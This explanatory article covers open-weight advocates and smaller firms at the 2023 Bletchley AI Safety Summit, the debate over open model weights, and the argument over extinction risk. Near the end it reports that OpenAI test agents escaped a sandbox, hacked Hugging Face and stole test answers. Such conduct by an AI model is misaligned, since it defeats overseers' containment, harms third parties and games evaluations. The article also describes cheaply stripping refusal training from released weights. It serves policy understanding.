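# Open-model advocates and smaller AI firms at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit

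## The summit and the firms invited to it

The AI Safety Summit was an international conference on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The UK government hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house north of London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 people came, including heads of government, ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners. Among them were people from several young AI companies, some of which let anyone download their models for free, and from Meta, the owner of Facebook, which did the same on a far larger scale. These company guests disagreed with the organisers, and often with each other, about whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, whether governments should worry about human extinction, and which companies were trying to shape regulation to their own advantage.

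### What the summit was about

The organisers kept the subject narrow. The UK government's introductory guide, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), set the focus on "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It singled out the risks of misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and of loss of control, where an advanced system stops following human intentions. The organisers left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international bodies already working on them, though participants discussed those topics too.

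The definition changes over time, since a frontier model stops qualifying once better ones appear. In late 2023 it covered only a few models. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, gave as its main examples the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. (A large language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, and picks up other skills in the process.) The paper left out powerful but narrower systems, such as OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E 3. This matters for at least one of the invited firms, whose best-known product was also an image generator.

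According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the first day consisted of roundtables on the risks and on what different parties should do about them, and the second covered cooperation between governments and companies. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023) records how Daniela Kluckert, a junior minister in Germany's digital ministry, described the format to a parliamentary committee two weeks later. She said that digital ministers from 28 states met people from business, science and civil society on the first day. On the second, national leaders and their representatives met in a small group, while the digital ministers held separate sessions. Perrigo's TIME article *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) reported that the main discussions took place behind closed doors.

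The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on the first day of the summit. In it, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that its developers have a particularly strong responsibility for its safety. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances. The declaration contains no binding rules and does not mention openly released models.

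### Foundation models, open weights and open source

A foundation model, under a definition the government borrowed from Stanford University, is trained on broad data at scale so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Most frontier models are foundation models, but many foundation models are much less capable than those at the frontier. Both terms apply regardless of who may hold a copy of the model.

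The second term, open-weight model, covers that. A trained model consists largely of its parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A large language model has billions of them. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it privately and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. The government's discussion paper put the cost of fine-tuning at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. The alternative is to keep the weights on the company's own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests and receive answers. The company can monitor use of the API, change the model behind it or switch it off, but it has no such control over a copy on somebody else's computer.

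To make a model open source in the strict sense, a developer has to release its weights, its code and enough information about the training data for outsiders to study the model and rebuild it, under a licence that lets them use and change it freely. Llama 2, the language model that Meta released in July 2023, does not meet this standard, because Meta did not disclose the training data in any detail and its licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The French start-up Mistral AI came closer with its first model, which had a standard open-source licence with no such condition, but it did not disclose its training data in any detail either.

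In 2023 few people distinguished open source from open weights. The summit's papers used "open-source" and "open access" for models whose weights were public. For example, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) noted that nobody can withdraw an open access model after its release. People who defended "open source" at Bletchley usually meant open weights.

### The firms

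Stability AI, based in London, was the most prominent British company on the open side. Its flagship was Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators with public weights, and it had also released language models. In its announcement before the summit, the company estimated that Stable Diffusion powered up to 80% of all AI-generated imagery and counted more than six million downloads of its language models. These figures are the company's own, though nobody doubted that its image models were very widely used. Stability AI said it would send Emad Mostaque, its founder and chief executive, and Ben Brooks, its head of public policy. It had recently testified to the UK Parliament and the US Congress, and had signed up to the voluntary AI commitments drawn up by the White House.

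Mistral AI was barely six months old at the time of the summit. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, had founded it in Paris that spring with two other researchers. In September it released the weights of Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters that could run on a good laptop but was far less capable than frontier models. Mensch nevertheless appears in the summit's group photograph with Rishi Sunak, the UK prime minister, Kamala Harris, the US vice president, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, as Innovators Under 35's *Arthur Mensch* (2024) notes with some amazement.

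Hugging Face mainly hosts models made by others. Developers use its website to publish and download models, including Meta's and Mistral's, so its business depended on a steady supply of open weights. It had also released some of its own, having led the volunteer project behind BLOOM, a large multilingual language model, in 2022. In its *Policy docs*, the company calls its position "responsible openness".

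Meta was the largest of the companies that published their models' weights. Its Llama 2 had quickly become the usual starting point for people who wanted to build on a language model without renting one. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, recalled in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Meta was strongly represented. It brought Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister.

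Some of the smaller companies, including Cohere, were not on the same side as Stability AI and Mistral. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had co-written the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design underlying nearly all large language models, and co-founded the company in Toronto two years later. Cohere was tiny next to Meta, and in autumn 2023 it sold businesses access to language models without releasing their weights, though it began releasing some the following year. Aleph Alpha had a similar business in Germany. Jonas Andrulis founded it in Heidelberg in 2019 after three years in AI research at Apple, according to Sifted's *Jonas Andrulis*. It sold its Luminous language models without publishing their weights and marketed itself on explainability and trustworthiness rather than openness.

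Conjecture, a small London company working on AI safety, fits neither camp. It released no large models, and its chief executive, Connor Leahy, was among the most vocal people warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Yet Leahy came from the open-model movement. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built language models and published their weights, code and training data. Few developers, if any, came closer to strict open source in those years. Both EleutherAI and Conjecture were on the summit's guest list.

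### Three lists

How far did these firms get into the summit? Three official documents give a partial answer.

The first is a list of confirmed attendees, another guidance page in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), last updated the day before the opening. It has 40 industry and related organisations, including all seven of the firms above. The UK technology news site UKTN reported in *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) that half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States and 34 were technology companies, of which 16 were start-ups or fast-growing young firms. Some allies of openness, such as the Mozilla Foundation, were on the civil-society side of the list. Cohere in effect appears twice, since its non-profit research arm, Cohere for AI, is also listed.

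The list names only organisations, so it does not show who represented Hugging Face or Aleph Alpha, or whether Gomez attended in person for Cohere. The obvious candidates for Hugging Face are Clément Delangue, its chief executive, and Irene Solaiman, its head of global policy, but the list does not confirm that either attended. Hugging Face records that Solaiman gave evidence to the House of Lords that same month. She and Sara Hooker, who ran Cohere for AI, were two of the eight outside experts who commented on the government's discussion paper during preparations for the summit.

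The second list, of companies that answered a government request before the summit, is much shorter. The request asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling", under which a company decides in advance what level of danger would make it slow down or pause. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) links to seven replies, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. (*Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a government press release of 27 October, counts only six and omits Inflection, which probably replied late.) Of the seven firms profiled here, only Meta appears. According to *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the government sent its request to seven named companies, so the absence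 of the other six firms doesn't show that they refused. The list mainly reflects whom officials thought worth asking.

The third comes from the second day, when a group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten participating firms: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Google owns Google DeepMind, so the list covers nine separate companies.

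| Firm | Weights of its main models public in autumn 2023 | Among the seven published safety policies | Named in the testing statement of 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stability AI | Yes | No | No |
| Hugging Face | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No |
| Aleph Alpha | No | No | No |
| Conjecture | No, released none | No | No |

Access narrowed from 40 organisations to ten, and most of the smaller firms were not among the ten. Openness does not seem to have kept them out. The two firms in the table that appear in the second-day statement both published their weights, and the three that published none are all missing from it. Size explains more, although it does not explain the inclusion of Mistral, which was younger than any of the firms left out.

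The official reason for the short guest list does not explain Mistral's inclusion either. Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, had said beforehand that the corporate places would go to companies "building the most powerful models". He presented this as a way of scrutinising them, not as a privilege, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*. Mistral's only public model was small, and xAI did not announce its first until a few days after the summit. Nationality may have played a part. The testing statement refers to governments and the companies developing AI "within their countries", and Mistral was the only firm in it from outside the United States and Britain. But Canada and Germany took part in the same session, while the Canadian firm Cohere and the German firm Aleph Alpha did not. The German government told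 the Bundestag committee that Britain alone had decided on the invitations.

None of the three lists explains why anyone was left out or records who spoke or what they said. The first is also incomplete, since it omits InstaDeep, an AI company that reported that its chief executive had attended on both days. Three weeks after the summit, a parliamentarian was still asking ministers to publish the invitation and attendance lists, in a written question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

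Open source was also discussed at the summit despite the absence of some firms. A German official told the committee that Robert Habeck, Germany's vice-chancellor, raised it when he attended the leaders' sessions on the second day. Habeck worried that open source, while letting everyone look inside a system, might also give attackers a way in. The official added that the scientists present disagreed sharply about it.

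## Whether open model weights make AI safer or more dangerous

Much of the disagreement the German official described was already in print when the summit opened. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* came out the day before, on 31 October 2023. Its signatories included LeCun, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, and Mensch and two of his colleagues at Mistral AI. More than 1,800 people eventually signed. They accepted that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but argued that proprietary technology has the same problems and that wider access makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight company control can protect society from large-scale harm.

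### The case for openness

The signatories' first argument was that outsiders with access to a model can find flaws that its developer has missed or kept quiet. Stability AI (2023) had made the same argument at more length in May, in written comments to a US Senate subcommittee. The company wrote that researchers and authorities can audit an open model, look for emerging risks and build new safeguards, but may have to trust the developer of a closed one. It pointed to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs many of the world's web servers and helps fly SpaceX's Falcon 9 rockets.

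The comparison with Linux is imperfect because faults in model weights are harder to find and fix. A programmer can read Linux's source code, find a bug and send in a fix, which most users will then install. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, so researchers have to run experiments on the model. If they find a fault, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't replace the copies that people already hold. Someone exploiting the fault will keep the old version, even if a careful bank switches to the new one.

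Open weights also let people outside the big companies do research. A university laboratory can rarely afford to train a large model, but it can download one and experiment on its internal workings, which an API seldom allows. The evidence since 2023 favours the open side fairly clearly on this point. Even the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government launched at the summit and later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), depends on open weights for some of its work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, acknowledges that certain kinds of safety research need them, including work by the institute's own Model Transparency team.

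Then there is dependence on a few suppliers. Stability AI told the senators that a bank or public agency with its own copy of a model can train it on confidential data without handing that data to anyone, and keeps control of the system. Amanda Brock, the chief executive of OpenUK, which represents the open technology sector, argued during the summit week that open models also limit the damage if one company's model fails and everyone relies on it. A Politico newsletter that OpenUK (2023) reproduced reports her remarks. (LeCun went further and accused the leading closed labs of using safety rules to protect themselves from competitors.)

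Mensch now puts most weight on this argument. In a July 2026 panel, RAISE Summit's *Who Controls AI?* (2026), he compared AI to energy, which a country can import up to a point before it becomes dependent on others. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, added that a country can take an open model from abroad and adapt it as its own, and the supplier can't then "shut the lights off".

### Regulating uses instead of models

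Mensch argued that a model is only a tool, so the law should govern what people do with it. In Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he described Mistral's models "almost as a programming language", which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software. He was answering critics of Mistral 7B, which would give detailed instructions for making a bomb when Llama, ChatGPT and Bard refused. Mensch said Mistral had deliberately left out moderation so that developers could decide what each application should refuse. He held the maker of the application responsible for its safety, though he thought companies like Mistral should supply the tools for the job.

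In November Mensch made the same argument against EU proposals to regulate foundation models, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted. He wrote that lawmakers do not regulate the C programming language just because people can use it to write malware, but instead ban the malware and strengthen the networks. Peter Cihon of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, took a milder position at the AI Fringe, a programme of public events around the summit. He said that regulation was needed but should target high-risk uses, whether the model is open or closed.

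This approach suits a medical chatbot or a program that screens job applicants, because a regulator can find, inspect and fine the company behind it. It does much less about a person who runs a model at home to plan an attack, because that person is both the user and the maker of the application. The comparison with C also depends on how much the model contributes. A language model can supply some of the skill needed to find a weak point in a company's network, whereas a programmer using C has to supply all of it.

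In 2023 the models supplied rather little, and Mensch's comparison was a fair description of his own product. But he applied it to foundation models in general, with no exception for more capable ones. In 2024 he told Henshall of TIME, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models." Stability AI had been more cautious, telling the Senate that extremely powerful models might need additional safeguards against serious misuse, such as security guidelines for their developers. It also suggested that authorities encourage cloud companies to report very large training runs.

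### What nobody can take back

The main objection to open weights is that developers can't switch off a model they discover is dangerous. Roundtable 2 at Bletchley, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, recorded this as a reason for particular concern about misuse. Surman values the same property because it means a foreign supplier can't switch a model off.

AISI's researchers noted that a developer who releases the weights permanently gives up the controls that an API offers. Stability AI said that it filtered images generated through its hosted services and that its licence prohibited unlawful uses. But those filters don't cover images generated with a downloaded copy, and a licence mainly restrains people who intend to obey it.

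Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but by 2023 researchers had found that anyone could cheaply remove this training from released weights (recounted in Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The safety of an open-weight model therefore depends mostly on what it can do, and much less on what its developer has trained it to refuse. Stability AI used a more durable safeguard for some versions of Stable Diffusion by removing potentially unsafe images from the training data, so that the models never learned from them.

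### What the summit papers say

The organisers did not try to settle this question. In the roundtable summaries that the UK government published, participants in roundtable 2 said open models provide transparency and enable research, and asked for an open discussion to balance these benefits against the risks. Participants in roundtable 7, on international cooperation, expected many more countries to host frontier AI systems within a few years, including open-source models "which can quickly spread". Roundtable 6 had open-source models on its agenda, but its published conclusions don't mention them. The scientists at roundtable 8 wanted to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and added that model size matters. A rule covering only the largest models would not have applied to a small one like Mistral 7B.

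In the Chair's Summary, the UK government listed open source sixth among eight topics for future summits. It wrote in a single sentence that open-source models might pose particular risks for safety but might also promote innovation and transparency, including in safety techniques.

Participants gave Politico similar accounts. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, said there was "no real consensus" at the roundtables she attended, and she seems to have been undecided herself. She compared the arguments for open source to saying that anyone can have a gun, but warned that a ban would hand all the power to the big companies. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, was more definite. He said he had seen tiny start-ups become billion-dollar companies within months by building on open source, and he thought there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way", though he didn't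 say what evidence would meet it.

### Marginal risk

At the AI Fringe, Cihon proposed asking how much worse AI makes a given problem, and then how much worse the problem gets if the model is openly available. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea of marginal risk into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets it out in six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, examines the defences already in place, gives evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

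As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 people attempt a certain fraud every year and 200 succeed. A company then publishes the weights of a new model, and the next year 210 succeed. Investigators find that 150 of the successful fraudsters used the model, but 140 of those would have succeeded with a search engine and existing software. The model's marginal risk is therefore ten frauds a year rather than 150.

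Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to earlier studies of threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons and found the research insufficient to establish how much risk open models added. This weakened the case for immediate restrictions, but it did not support Mensch's claim that there was no risk, because the amount of added risk remained unknown.

The test also misses harm that builds up over successive releases, and this gap grows as models improve. In the invented example, suppose that companies release ten models in a row and that each raises the number of successful frauds by 5% over the previous level. Every company can truthfully describe its own contribution as small, but the number of frauds rises from 200 to about 326. Because the baseline includes the damage from earlier releases, a company that waits for a competitor to publish something dangerous can then publish its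 own version with almost no marginal risk. People also keep adapting a model for years, with better tools and further training, so a comparison made on the day of release may not stay accurate.

### Two experiments from 2025

OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model for several years before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers usually test an open model as they release it, but Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger version of gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could adapt an existing model but not build one from scratch. They trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, then trained it further in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in cybersecurity.

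The biology training had a clear effect, but the modified model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its threshold for high risk, on only one of the team's four biology tests, by a single point. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing. The cybersecurity training barely helped. On simulated attacks against whole networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

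OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do with existing open models in biology, and OpenAI considered this when deciding to release it. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the comparison, if anything, overstated the added risk, because the researchers did not give competing open models the same malicious training. They also recognized a gap in the marginal-risk test, warning that a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level without an obvious jump in any one release.

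The other experiment tested whether developers can build a safeguard that survives release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and kept text related to biological threats out of the training data. Most of the researchers came from EleutherAI and AISI, a collaboration that reflects some of the shift in positions since 2023. The original idea was Biderman's.

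Their filter first searched every document for words from a list of suspicious terms. The simpler version dropped any document with at least two of them, which removed about 8% of the main training data. In the other version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers then tested the models on biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous knowledge. On one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no visible loss.

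More importantly, the filtered models' ignorance lasted even when the team tried to teach them the missing material over as many as 10,000 training steps, using about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. Attackers could undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement at more than tenfold.

The researchers acknowledged several limits to their results. Their models were small and weaker than other open models of the same size. Someone with enough good data and determination could train them for longer than the researchers did. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, and none of the defences withstood an attack that combined this with further training. Filtering seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general tendencies such as producing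 abusive text. It may also need to be thorough. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology text in the training data for gpt-oss, on top of some filtering, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on its biology scores.

Open-model advocates were right that their methods could produce better safeguards, but the usual safeguards were as weak as critics said. *Deep Ignorance* also makes it harder to defend Mensch's view that safety is mainly the job of whoever builds the application, because only the developer who trains the original model can choose what to leave out of its training data.

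### Open weights in 2026

The companies that defended open weights at Bletchley have since followed different release policies. Mistral still publishes weights, including those of large models, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that it has reaffirmed its commitment to doing so. However, it has offered some models only through an API, beginning with Mistral Large in February 2024. Cohere has moved towards openness. It published the weights of Command R in 2024 and Command A in 2025, but under a licence that bars commercial use without a separate agreement.

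Meta has moved away from open weights. It published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, but that July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta's next flagship model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without public weights. LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a company based in Paris.

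The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies that had little part in the argument at Bletchley. AISI's July 2026 study of two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, found that they performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Soon after the study, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. For AI capabilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap at four to eight months.

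Open models can also now do things that looked out of reach in OpenAI's tests. One of AISI's exercises simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, until it stalled at step 11. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this is some way from breaking into a well-protected company. The open models were cheaper to run. A long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far, compared with about $85 with Opus. The models' safeguards hardly hindered the researchers, who asked again when DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task.

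AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. Restricting open releases in Britain would do little to lengthen that time while the leading open models come from China. This is a better argument for Dowden's high bar to restricting open models than the one he gave in 2023, though it doesn't show that the models are safe.

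The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which grew out of the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, covers much the same trade-off. It also considers how society can protect itself when a model's safeguards fail, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or keeping offline backups. The more than 100 experts who guided the report found little evidence so far on how well such measures work against AI-related harms.

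Attackers have meanwhile started to use open models in earnest. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), a post of 24 November, describes the attacks that staff at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen since September. Alexander Martin (2026) summarised the post for The Record, a cybersecurity news site, in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The agency had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which were faster, more persistent and cheaper to carry out. It attributed the lower costs largely to the spread of automated hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

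Both sides can cite these findings. The agency stressed that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. A marginal-risk analysis limited to attackers' capabilities would therefore have found almost nothing, even as the number of attacks rose, so the analysis must also include cost and scale. Mensch's preferred remedy was also partly in place, since hacking has long been a crime in Britain, but it did not prevent the rise. On the other hand, some of the attackers used closed models through illegal resellers, and the agency gave no figure for how many attacks relied on open ones. Its main advice was to get the basics of security right, which is close to what Mensch meant by strengthening the networks.

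## Whether governments should have been discussing extinction

In the weeks before the summit, some of the guests argued about whether AI could cause human extinction and whether governments should spend time on that risk. Unlike cyberattacks, which ministers can already see, this harm is hypothetical. Gomez thought it was a distraction and LeCun dismissed it outright, while Leahy wanted governments to halt the technology that might cause it.

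### The arguments in October 2023

Gomez told the Guardian on 29 October, three days before the summit opened, that long-term risk deserved study but distracted public policy from present harms, above all misinformation. His argument holds only if governments have a roughly fixed amount of attention for AI, so that time spent on extinction leaves less for everything else, and if the present harms are more pressing.

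Gomez had been blunter in a June interview, which Mollman (2023) summarised for Fortune in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*. He thought a takeover by a superintelligent machine was exceptionally improbable and called it "absurd" to spend all our time debating one. He worried instead about bot farms that flood social media with fake people, and about patients who take medical advice from a chatbot with no doctor involved.

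LeCun told the Financial Times that the idea of AI killing humanity was "preposterous", in the same interview in which he accused rival companies of seeking regulatory capture. He argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, or Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. He said that AI systems at the time did not understand the world and could not plan or reason. When machines did become smarter than people, he believed, engineers could build "moral character" into them, much as laws govern human behaviour. He therefore thought the debate was premature until somebody had designed a system that could learn as well as a cat, and he compared regulating frontier models to regulating jet airlines in 1925.

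Leahy told the Guardian on 20 October that if companies build systems more capable than people and nobody controls them, the future will belong to those systems. He called for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things at least as well as a person. His argument assumes that companies can build such systems fairly soon, that they don't yet know how to control them, and that governments could make everyone stop.

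Gomez's position doesn't depend on LeCun's, because a risk can be real and still deserve little of ministers' time if it is remote enough or nobody can do much about it yet.

### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Others shared Gomez's view. In 2023 the editors of Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out a catastrophe.

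Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that whether one worry displaces another is an empirical question. Suppose a minister spends ten hours a month on AI. If she moves three of them to extinction, she has seven left for everything else. But if the alarm persuades her to spend 20 hours on AI, she can give five to extinction and still have 15 for other harms. Häggström, a mathematician who openly sympathizes with the people worried about extinction, cites a preliminary study of what happened after two widely reported open letters on AI risk in spring 2023. Attention and resources for AI ethics, the field that deals with harms such as bias, grew during the rest of that year. The growth can't be attributed to the letters, because so much else was happening in AI at the time, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the supply of attention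 is fixed.

The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years and how much it would matter, though the questions varied between experiments.

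The extinction headlines led readers to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not make readers less worried about immediate harms. Readers' rating of AI's capacity to cause those harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third that could have been chance.

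One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

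Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, and their results count against Gomez's remark about the public's "mind space". They did not measure how ministers use their time, so his claim about policy remains largely untested. The summit's agenda offers a little evidence on that claim. Only one of the first day's eight roundtables was about loss of control. Another covered crime, election disruption and inequality, and according to the UK government, its participants used the language of extinction for such harms, calling them "an existential threat to democracy". Still, the organisers had formally left misinformation to other international bodies, so Gomez had some reason to complain.

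Briefings in Canada, where Cohere has its headquarters, give a rough measure of how much of legislators' time such discussions take. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026), the Canadian lead of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, reports that more than 135 members of parliament and senators have been briefed since July 2025, each for at least half an hour. That is at least 67 hours in about 16 months. More than 40 Canadian parliamentarians now publicly support the group's statement. Half an hour is little time for each legislator, though support on that scale may take up more of parliament's time later.

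Gomez has kept to his view, and for a while he also criticised the people who disagreed with it. On 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then failed to keep him out, Gomez wrote to Cohere's staff about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has turned much of its attention to AI risk. Two of the board members who removed Altman had links to it. In the letter, which Brownell confirmed with the company (*Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez slams effective altruism in wake of OpenAI scandal*, 2023), Gomez objected to the movement's "self righteousness" and warned that people who believe they are uniquely qualified to save humanity tend to take extreme actions. His warning may be a good reason to be careful about who sits on a board, but it has no bearing on whether the risk exists. In September 2026 he was still challenging doomsday predictions,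 this time at a Canadian AI conference (Kervin, *AI companies need to show their work*, 2026).

### Misinformation as the nearer danger

Mensch made a sharper version of the same argument in February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi. Altman had just proposed an international agency for AI, like the one for atomic energy, and Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published a long essay on the dangers of advanced systems. In an interview with Le Monde and the radio station France Inter, which Le Monde reported in *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, Mensch said that such warnings were "mostly distraction tactics" and that the extreme risks were "still science fiction". He said the real near-term risk was massive influence on how people think and vote.

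Gomez had called the extinction debate a distraction without saying that anyone intended it as one. Mensch said the speeches were deliberate diversions by the companies that own the most influential chatbots. His only evidence of intent was that a diversion would suit them. Even if the companies did have a selfish motive, their warnings could still be true.

Both men worried about what AI could do to public opinion, but they had different mechanisms in mind. Gomez said in June 2023 that people are "herd animals", so a bot farm that repeats an idea often enough, and makes everyone seem to agree with it, will change what they believe. He wanted social networks to verify that their users are human so that people could filter out the bots.

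Mensch worried about the chatbots themselves. He had warned of an "information oligopoly" built on assistants such as ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, which he called potential "thought control instruments". He also feared attempts to manipulate elections. Gomez's remedy would not address these concerns, because chatbot users already know they are talking to a machine.

If either mechanism works on a large scale, governments have good reason to act on it before the question of extinction is settled. But a serious danger to elections doesn't by itself show that ministers should have discussed it instead of extinction. Gomez's argument also depends on his premise that ministers have a fixed amount of attention to give.

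### Capability and motive in LeCun's argument

LeCun's statement that AI could not plan or reason was a reasonable description of the systems available in 2023. Participants in roundtable 3 at Bletchley, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, similarly noted that current systems needed human prompting, generally failed when asked to plan over time towards a goal, and could do little in the real world. They also expected future models to improve in all three areas.

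Governments were right to discuss extinction. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a guest at the Bletchley summit, without anyone directing them. *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026) summarises an interview in which Leahy describes the attack. OpenAI had given the agents a test inside a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from the internet. They escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with an internet connection. They then found a second unknown flaw, in Hugging Face's systems, and stole the answers to the test. Leahy is not neutral, but LeCun doesn't deny that the agents broke out. For practical purposes, agents that complete such a sequence are planning.

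LeCun now makes exceptions to his claim that current AI merely reproduces accumulated human knowledge. At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he excluded mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, on the Korean site iNews24). These are big exceptions, because mathematics is a demanding test of reasoning and agents use software skills to escape sandboxes. His old comparisons with a cat and with a teenager learning to drive are about how quickly a machine learns. The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle that question, but an agent can be dangerous without learning quickly.

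Greater capability cannot refute his claim about motives, however, and Häggström accepts its starting point. The orthogonality thesis in philosophy holds that almost any final goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence. It follows that a very intelligent machine need not want to rule people, but also that it need not want to look after them.

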